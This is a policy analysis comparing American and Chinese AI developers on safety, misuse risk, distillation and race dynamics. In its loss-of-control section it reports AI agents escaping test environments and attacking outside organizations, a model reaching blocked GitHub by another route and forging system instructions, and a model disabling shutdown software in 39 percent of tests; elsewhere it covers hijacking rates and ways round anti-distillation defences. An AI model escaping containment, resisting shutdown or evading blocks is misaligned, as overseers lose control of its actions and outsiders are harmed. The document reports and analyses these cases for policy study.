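The evaluator, CAISI, is part of the US government, which is a rival of China's and wants customers to buy American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI designed some of the tests and keeps them private, so outsiders can't check the questions. It also counts political bias as a risk. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, which matters to someone asking about Chinese politics but has no bearing on cyberattacks or weapons.

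Even so, CAISI has published findings that don't help its government's case, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. In May 2026, it also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

A bigger problem for estimating ρ is that CAISI did not test the Chinese companies' own online services. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a private user would, but tested the American models with all their makers' protections. That comparison is fair for a customer who leaves Claude to run GLM privately, but one who moves to Zhipu's website may find stronger filters there.

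An American open-weight model is not necessarily safer. Of the models Gray Swan tested, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to hijack, with attacks succeeding in 94.3 percent of cases. A business that switched to it from a closed American model would have taken on more risk of hijacking without sending any work to China.

### Cyberattacks, and how ρ can fall below 1

GLM-5.2 refused only questions that sounded malicious. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly found that the safeguards on Moonshot's model did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

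Kimi K3 was much worse at those operations than the strongest American models. The two institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The strongest American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average.

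A weak model that always helps can therefore be less dangerous than a strong one that usually refuses. Let g be the share of malicious attempts that get past a model's safeguards, and s the share of those attempts that then succeed. If every success does the same damage,

ρ = (g × s at the less careful developer) ÷ (g × s at the cautious developer).

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model did so in seven of ten. If we use these success rates as s and assume that K3 never refuses, so that its g is 1, then ρ is 0.1 ÷ (0.7g), where g is the closed model's value. ρ equals 1 when that g is one seventh.

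| Attempts that get past the closed model's safeguards | ρ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 |
| 14% | 1 |
| 30% | 0.5 |

If the closed model's safeguards let through 30 percent of attempts, moving every attacker to K3 would halve the number of successful attacks, so the restriction would reduce harm even with a leakage rate of 100 percent. If the safeguards let through only 5 percent, the same move would nearly triple successful attacks.

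These numbers are illustrative, since there were only ten attempts and nobody defended the simulated network. They are also measured per attempt, not per attacker. Someone with a private copy of K3 can keep trying, while a closed provider may notice the first attempts and ban the account. Ten independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, so ρ could be well above the figures in the table if measured per attacker.

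Ordinary crime doesn't require the strongest model either. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. For attacks that any decent model can support, s is similar everywhere and the model with weaker safeguards is more dangerous. But ρ is close to zero for attacks that only the strongest models can carry out, until a less careful developer catches up.

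### Biological weapons

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded how fully the models answered without checking accuracy, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one. There is some evidence that Chinese models know the subject. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in translation by Huxiu, puts DeepSeek-R1's score on a virology test at 38.6 percent, against a human average of 22.6 percent.

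These tests don't support a specific value for ρ, but on this evidence it is probably above 1 for a person who asks directly and gives up after a refusal. This is less clear for someone who keeps trying, because Gray Swan found that sustained pressure weakens models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Test scores are also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone grow and spread a pathogen, which takes materials and laboratory skill.

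### What open weights change

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove its safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

Nobody can monitor how people use private copies of an open-weight model, either. A company that hosts the model for others can choose to monitor requests and close accounts, as Anthropic does with its own models, so this risk comes more from private copies and lax hosts than from open-weight models in general.

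Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The filter that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in June protected every copy in use, because the company controlled them all. Moonshot has reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but people who downloaded K3 still have the older model. Leaving material about attacks out of the training data should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because it leaves less for a user to unlock. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

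Open models have safety benefits too. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models by downloading them and running them on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of the closed American models, it needed versions without the outer safeguards, which the public can't get. Users who run their own copy of a model can also avoid sharing data with a provider, as Hugging Face wanted to do during its break-in, and no company or foreign government can withdraw that copy.

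The risks of open weights aren't limited to Chinese models. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* treats the popularity of those models as a sign of how little developer-controlled safeguards can achieve. But OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral also release weights, and users can alter their models just as freely. If an American law restricted only closed models, some users of OpenAI's closed models could switch to gpt-oss, the company's own open model.

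### How the companies compare

In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine AI developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The institute organized a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
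|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu AI | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

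A customer who leaves Anthropic for any of the three Chinese companies moves to a developer with lower grades in every column. But the same is true of a customer who leaves for xAI or Mistral, and both have lower overall grades than Zhipu and Alibaba. Zhipu and Alibaba also got better grades than Meta on current harms.

The grades can't be converted into hazard ratios. Much of the index rewards companies for publishing their plans and test results, which may make a company safer but doesn't show how much harm its models do. The index omits Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi, which have all gained users. It also has no separate grade for the security of model weights, and CAISI tested models but not the companies' defences against theft.

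Weight security could matter a great deal, because a thief who copied a closed model would have something like an open-weight model, but stronger than any available for download and without the provider's filters or monitoring. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone what a thief would have taken, so if two models are equally capable, the open one is riskier. But if the closed model is much stronger, a small chance of its theft could be more dangerous than the release of the weaker one. Chinese companies increasingly face the risk of theft too. Alibaba, for example, withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

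The leading companies have also become less cautious. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this system of voluntary promises began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Making a pause depend on competitors writes the displacement objection into a company's own safety policy, and narrows the gap between cautious and less careful developers by lowering the cautious ones' standards.

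### What Chinese rules cover

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does at federal level, but mostly to prevent other harms. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* require companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China to keep out illegal content, protect personal data and avoid discrimination. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the government. Rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post.

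The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that these binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They don't require developers to assess what a malicious user could do with a model, however capable it is. The rules reduce some harms to Chinese users of chatbots, but they don't cover a hacker in another country who runs GLM privately.

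In China, the dangers that worry frontier researchers appear instead in guidance that does not bind companies. The latest *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2026, warns of models that acquire permissions without authorization, deceive evaluators and conceal their abilities. The national cybersecurity standards committee prepared it under the supervision of the internet regulator, Arab48 reported. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which proposes limits for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

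Companies have a mixed record on their safety promises. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but two years later the Future of Life Institute found none from Zhipu. DeepSeek says it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses, but outsiders can check this only for models whose results it publishes.

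SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 percent, of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by mid-September 2026. Only nine of the models had results available by launch. The percentage somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because SemiAnalysis did not count a test of a company's main model for the smaller versions released with it. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison, and the companies may have run tests that they did not publish. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

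Chinese policy was changing by the end of 2026. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that Beijing might soon change its approach to open-weight models. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and suggested limits on offering "world-leading" language models abroad. Charles Li of TeamT5 thought Beijing increasingly saw these abilities as strategic assets. Even with that motive, a ban could help foreign defenders by leaving attackers outside China with weaker tools, but it would not take the banned tools away from hackers who work for the Chinese state.

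### Loss of control and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI received the two best grades in the AI Safety Index, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. They then disclosed the year's most serious known cases of AI agents attacking outsiders by themselves.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that they first got out of their test environment through an internal tool for installing software, which had internet access. Australia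 has since said that an OpenAI agent also breached a government health portal.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

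No Chinese laboratory has disclosed a comparable break-in, but their technical papers describe similar behaviour. DeepSeek reported that a model that had been denied access to GitHub reached it by another route, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. In Alibaba's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to look for answers, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also tried. The tests did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute but did not try to attack other companies.

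The difference could come from weaker models, better luck or less disclosure. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American federal law has no comprehensive requirement for public disclosure either. The victim of the Hugging Face attack made it public before OpenAI published its account. Colville doubts that victims in China would be as free to speak. Zhipu published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 found, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases.

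Models from the leading American companies did better in tests of behaviour. In Gray Swan's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8 percent of cases, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst. Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and found it safer than earlier versions, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But when the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the software meant to stop it in 39 percent of tests. That fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

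A stronger model can misbehave less often and still do more damage, because it is better at turning a bad decision into a successful attack. OpenAI was running hundreds of agents at once on hacking tasks, which gave a rare failure many chances to happen. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the models that attacked Hugging Face, so its low score may partly reflect what OpenAI learned from the incident. There is too little evidence to say whether ρ for loss of control is above or below 1.

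The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened while the companies were testing their own models, so they would have happened whichever developer customers used. For this kind of harm, where customers go matters much less than which developer builds the most capable models and how carefully it tests them.

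## Does slowing the leader also slow its followers?

People who raise the displacement objection usually assume that if the leading American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones will continue at the same speed and eventually take the lead. But if Chinese laboratories depend on American work, as Abiri's argument implies, restricting the American laboratories also slows the Chinese ones, which makes a delay more likely to reduce harm.

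The best-known way for a follower to benefit from a leader is distillation (training on another model's outputs). An article on ChinaTalk, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, uses the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. A lab a few months behind can copy methods the leader has already shown to work, and buy training data for much less than the leader paid when it was new. It may also learn from published research, gossip or spies.

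### How far behind are Chinese models?

Several groups have estimated the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of capability, and only American models have topped it since 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute compares models on hacking tasks, and NDTV reported its 2026 results. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire cited the joint American and British assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) also examined K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave a general figure based on past trends.

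| Source | Models compared | Test | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023 to 2025 | General index | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Fist and colleagues | Chinese or open-weight and the frontier | Past trends | About 8 |
| NDTV | Chinese open-weight and closed | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
| CFR | Kimi K3 and American | Cyber capabilities | About 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American | Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
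| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch. Epoch groups models by openness rather than nationality, so an American open-weight model counts as a follower. On hacking tasks, the gap was between six and ten months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. The very short gap in the last row comes from an index that gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short programming tasks, where K3 is strongest.

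The 2.7 percent gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index is a difference between scores on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, so it can't be converted into months. According to The Next Web (2026), the best American model scored 1,503 in March and the best Chinese one 1,464. By the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

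Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leaders reached the followers' present level. For judging a restriction, the time followers will need to reach the leaders' present level matters more. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Zhipu would match Claude Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its April release if each kept to its own trend. The trend for Chinese models as a group implied 11 months. These lags are longer than the backward-looking estimates because Anthropic's scores were rising faster than those of its Chinese rivals.

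Release dates also don't count the time that a laboratory keeps a model to itself. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for such delays, because Chinese laboratories tend to release their models sooner. Added to Epoch's average, that makes the lag about nine months from the day an American model is ready. This is the better estimate for judging a restriction, since a developer that withholds a model does so from the day it could have released it.

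### How much progress do followers borrow?

ChinaTalk bases its answer on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, which starts from computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Past growth in capability with computing power suggests that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, to estimate that distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven that Epoch measured.

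The match leaves little room for any other kind of drafting. If copied methods, cheaper data and stolen secrets also help, then either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or the advantage in computing power is worth more than 13. ChinaTalk thinks the computing advantage is worth more, and suspects drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than the institute's figure.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not the institute's own method, shows how the numbers fit together. Going from equal computing power to 16 times as much takes four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, so

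lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power).

On this scale 6.5 months is two doublings, so distillation helps a follower as much as having four times the computing power would.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) came to a similar conclusion. It guessed that distillation could make a laboratory's computing power go several times further, but not the ten times or so needed to make up for the shortage it thought many Chinese companies faced. One piece of evidence was Olmo 3, an American open-weight model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of its training method, so the gain from distillation in that case was at most sixfold.

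Distillation also works less well for smaller copies. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a graduate-level science test. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Epoch and the Institute for Progress both relied on experiments with R1, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if their estimates were independent.

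### Limits on computing and delays in release

A government could slow AI by limiting what laboratories put into research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. It could instead let them keep building but require them to hold each new model longer before release. ChinaTalk argues that these two policies affect the gap between the leader and its followers differently.

A limit on computing power slows the leader while followers keep learning from models already on the market, so the lead shrinks. It shrinks by a smaller proportion than the computing power does, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, the lead calculated by the formula would fall by a quarter, before counting what followers gain by learning from the leader's models. The actual lead depends on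 whether that learning shortens the calculated lead by a fixed share or by a fixed number of months.

| Computing power given up | US advantage | Lead before drafting (months) | Actual lead if drafting wins back half | Actual lead if drafting wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

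ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would erase a good part of America's lead but probably not all of it. The formula supports that conclusion if the cut is half, but a cut of three quarters might erase the whole lead.

The table holds China's computing power and effort constant. A long restriction would give Chinese chipmakers time to improve, although the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the largest of them, SMIC, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Beijing might also spend more if the lead came within reach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI to improve industry and public services, not to reach artificial general intelligence. But they set that goal while America was ahead, and might change it if the gap narrowed.

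Limits on automated research would mostly reduce leading developers' future lead rather than their current one. Epoch AI thinks their best models may soon speed up their research so much that the gap with followers widens even if the ratio of computing power stays the same. A rule against using AI this way would prevent that.

If the leaders stopped improving their models altogether, followers would eventually catch up and move ahead. A follower that kept everything it had learned from the leader and continued at its usual speed would catch up in about 6.5 months. If it needed ever better models to learn from, it would slow to the pace its own computing power allows, and catching up could take as long as 13 months. Dependence on the leader can therefore delay displacement during a halt, but it can't prevent it if the halt is one-sided and permanent.

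Delaying only the release of models lets the leader keep improving them while followers have to learn from older ones. Suppose American laboratories already hold new models for two months before release, and Chinese laboratories match them seven months after release. If a new rule makes the American laboratories hold models for six more months, the result depends on how much that also delays the Chinese laboratories.

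| Delay passed on to followers | Months from US release to Chinese equivalent | Months from US model being ready to Chinese equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| 3 months | 4 | 12 |
| 6 months | 7 | 15 |

If followers don't depend on the leader at all, the American lead in released models shrinks to a month, although American laboratories are as far ahead as before. If followers are delayed by the full six months, the gap between released models stays the same and the lead of unreleased American models grows. ChinaTalk expects something close to the second result because it estimates that drafting saves followers about six months. It also doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the revenue American companies lost by waiting.

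But a delay can't slow followers by more than the time they save by following the leader. If they save 6.5 months, a rule that delayed American releases by a year would let them match an American model just six weeks after its release. Longer delays therefore become steadily less effective at holding followers back. Delays also work only if nobody steals the withheld model or distils it through a customer with early access. And delaying release doesn't prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during testing.

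### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety laws require much less than a halt or a six-month delay. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the laws then under discussion in California, New York and Congress. These laws would mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

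Alexander estimated that testing would cost about $25 million, based on the budgets of two non-profit organizations that do similar work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff time and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. With 2 percent added to its costs, an American laboratory that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could train one about 9.8 times the size.

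He equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling again counts equally, a drop from tenfold to 9.8-fold would shorten that lead by three to six days. Even if he underestimated the cost several times over, the loss would be small next to a lead of seven months. This is a strong reply to the claim that disclosure and testing rules would give China the lead. It doesn't apply to a rule that makes laboratories wait, because waiting a month sets them back a month, however little money it takes.

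Alexander also thought that rules on how people use AI could do more damage, because a lead in computing power doesn't make up for slow adoption. He expected China to compete hardest in putting AI to practical use. His example of such a rule was Colorado's 2024 law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess AI systems for discrimination every year.

### How important is distillation?

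In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, co-author of the *ATOM Report* on open-model downloads, replied in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that he did not consider distillation crucial to what Chinese laboratories could do. He also doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months, which directly challenges the 6.5-month estimate.

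Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much, but that MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Training on another model's answers is a research problem in itself, though, and sometimes makes the model being trained worse. Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a leading model's skill, is a greater obstacle. The model being trained has to generate its own attempts at each task, which takes most of the computing power, and another company's model can't generate them for it.

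*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, partly answers this. An American model can grade the student's attempts, which is useful when success is hard to check, as in converting a large program to another language. It can also write practice tasks and clean up training data. So distillation can improve reinforcement learning even though the student still does most of the computing.

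CNAS also points to the effort the companies put into distillation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but it is so much cheaper than buying chips that companies would do it even if it saved them only a few weeks.

CNAS overstates its case when it says that even a third of the 150 to 400 billion tokens would exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion used in one stage of R1's training. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as much.

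Kimi K3's release date is some evidence for Lambert's view. K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5, which customers could not use for about half of that time. Yet scaling01 found K3 as good as Fable 5 at writing the specialized code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Moonshot can't have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Fable 5's answers in five weeks. It could have learned from older Claude models, but it evidently did not need long access to Fable 5 to match it on that task.

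Moonshot says that changes to K3's architecture, not distillation, produced its gains. McGuire told CFR that the White House says the company used both data taken illicitly from American laboratories and banned American chips in Thailand. Both accounts could be partly right. DeepSeek has published original methods that others have adopted, and Zhipu says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. Chinese researchers would keep such ideas even if American developers slowed down.

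Epoch AI still doubts that Chinese laboratories innovate faster than American ones. American companies have more computing power for experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. They developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Several other laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. American companies also copy Chinese ones, because Chinese companies publish so much of their work.

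Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She also described other leaks. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee of stealing secrets, many of them about its AI chips, and in April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. Holding back releases would not stop leaks like these, but slower research would leave less for others to steal.

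There are two explanations for the steady gap between American and Chinese AI. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a constant lag of a few months looks like a repeating cycle in which Chinese companies distil an American model and then release their own. Epoch attributes the steady gap to the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, which has probably not changed much. An American slowdown would hold China back under the first explanation but mostly wouldn't under the second, so the steady gap alone can't settle the question.

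### The defences of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to distillation, 12 times the February figure, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Alibaba's campaign accounted for 151 million of these exchanges and focused on software engineering and other long tasks, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and both companies have a commercial interest in blaming rivals' success on copying. But Lambert wrote his assessment before the larger campaigns became public.

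The September report also changes what we know about who distils. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, had argued that independent start-ups distil because they lack the usage data that China's large technology companies have, and noted that Anthropic had not caught those large companies doing it. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign of all. Large companies may need distillation less, but it is still useful to them despite the data they have.

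American laboratories have responded by making distillation harder. In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards.

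One way around the restrictions is to buy access from Chinese resellers known as transfer stations, which route requests to Claude through other countries. Some resellers also sell their customers' questions and the answers they receive as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved substantially.

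The defences are weakest in programming, because a programmer's own computer has to carry out the model's actions. Anthropic can hide Claude's reasoning about a bug, but not which files it edits or which tests it runs. A rival can record those actions, check the finished code automatically and train on whatever works. Programming is also where, according to ChinaTalk, China has borrowed most and come closest to the American frontier, and programming skill carries over to hacking. The capabilities most important to keep from followers during a slowdown may therefore be among the easiest to copy.

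### What would show that followers depend on leaders?

The most direct test would be a period of several months in which the leading laboratories released nothing new. If followers depend heavily on the leaders' releases, their progress should slow once they have absorbed what is already available. Otherwise, it should continue on trend. The pauses of summer 2026 were too short to test this, and the companies kept releasing models. Any slowdown would take time to appear, because even a laboratory that learned of a new method immediately might need three months for a new training run.

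Comparing companies and tasks would also help show whether followers depend on distillation. If they do, a start-up with little data of its own should slow more than Alibaba, and progress should slow most on the skills that followers had been copying. Researchers would need new tests that no laboratory has trained for, because good scores on familiar tests may only reflect preparation.

The closest thing to such a test began in late 2026, when the new defences cut followers off from some of the leaders' outputs. In November, people familiar with the companies told Reuters that the defences had slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, but instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model. One source attributed the delay partly to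 the defences.

Moonshot reacted by distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to one of Reuters' sources. If that is true, Moonshot values access to leaders' outputs but can get them from more than one company. A slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI alone would then hold followers back much less than one that also covered Google and Meta.

The evidence is weak because the sources were anonymous and much else changed at the same time. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and a model that large could have run late anyway. On 19 November the United States also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects that losing this access completely would lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan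 said that the defences would affect some Chinese laboratories sooner, because companies use distilled data mainly to refine models they have already built. Losing computing power would do more harm to the large training runs behind each new flagship.

Forecasts made before these changes give a baseline. In August, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organizations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026, and scaling01's trends for Moonshot and Zhipu pointed to late December. Both forecasts assumed that progress would continue at past rates, but distillation was easier for most of the period those rates cover. If a Chinese equivalent arrived on time, that would be evidence against Chinese developers depending strongly on American models. If it arrived in mid-2027, the delay could reflect that dependence or, equally, the loss of rented chips. The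 loss of chips would be a weaker explanation if companies that train mainly on chips inside China were just as late.

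## What do models of technology races say about handicapping the cautious developer?

The break-even arithmetic treated each developer's safeguards as fixed. But a developer that fears losing its lead may weaken its safeguards, and some leading companies' promises to pause now depend on what competitors do. Models of technology races include this response by letting each developer choose how much speed to give up for safety, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. In some of these models, slowing only the cautious developer raises the chance of a disaster even if no customers, staff or money move to anyone else.

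### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race ends before they finish.

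Suppose for now that two teams have fixed safety levels. Team A, the cautious one, has a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.8. Team B has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.5.

| Change | A's score | B's score | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | A | 0.20 |
| A loses 0.2 of capability | 0 | 0.10 | B | 0.50 |
| A loses 0.2 and cuts its safety to 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 | A | 0.35 |
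| Both lose 0.2 | 0 | −0.10 | A | 0.20 |

Handicapping A alone more than doubles the risk. A can win the race back by taking fewer precautions, but the risk is still higher than before the restriction. If both teams lose the same amount, the risk does not change. A handicap of less than 0.1 would not raise the risk either, because A would still win.

A rule that covers everyone can still favour the less careful team if it takes more capability from the leader. Halving both teams' capabilities would take 0.5 from A and only 0.3 from B, and B would win with a score of −0.2 to A's −0.3.

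Armstrong and colleagues let the teams choose their safety levels. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

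If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

When A leads by Δ and has chosen safety s, B can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning gives it an expected payoff of at most s − Δ. Letting A win gives it an expected s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. A chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition.

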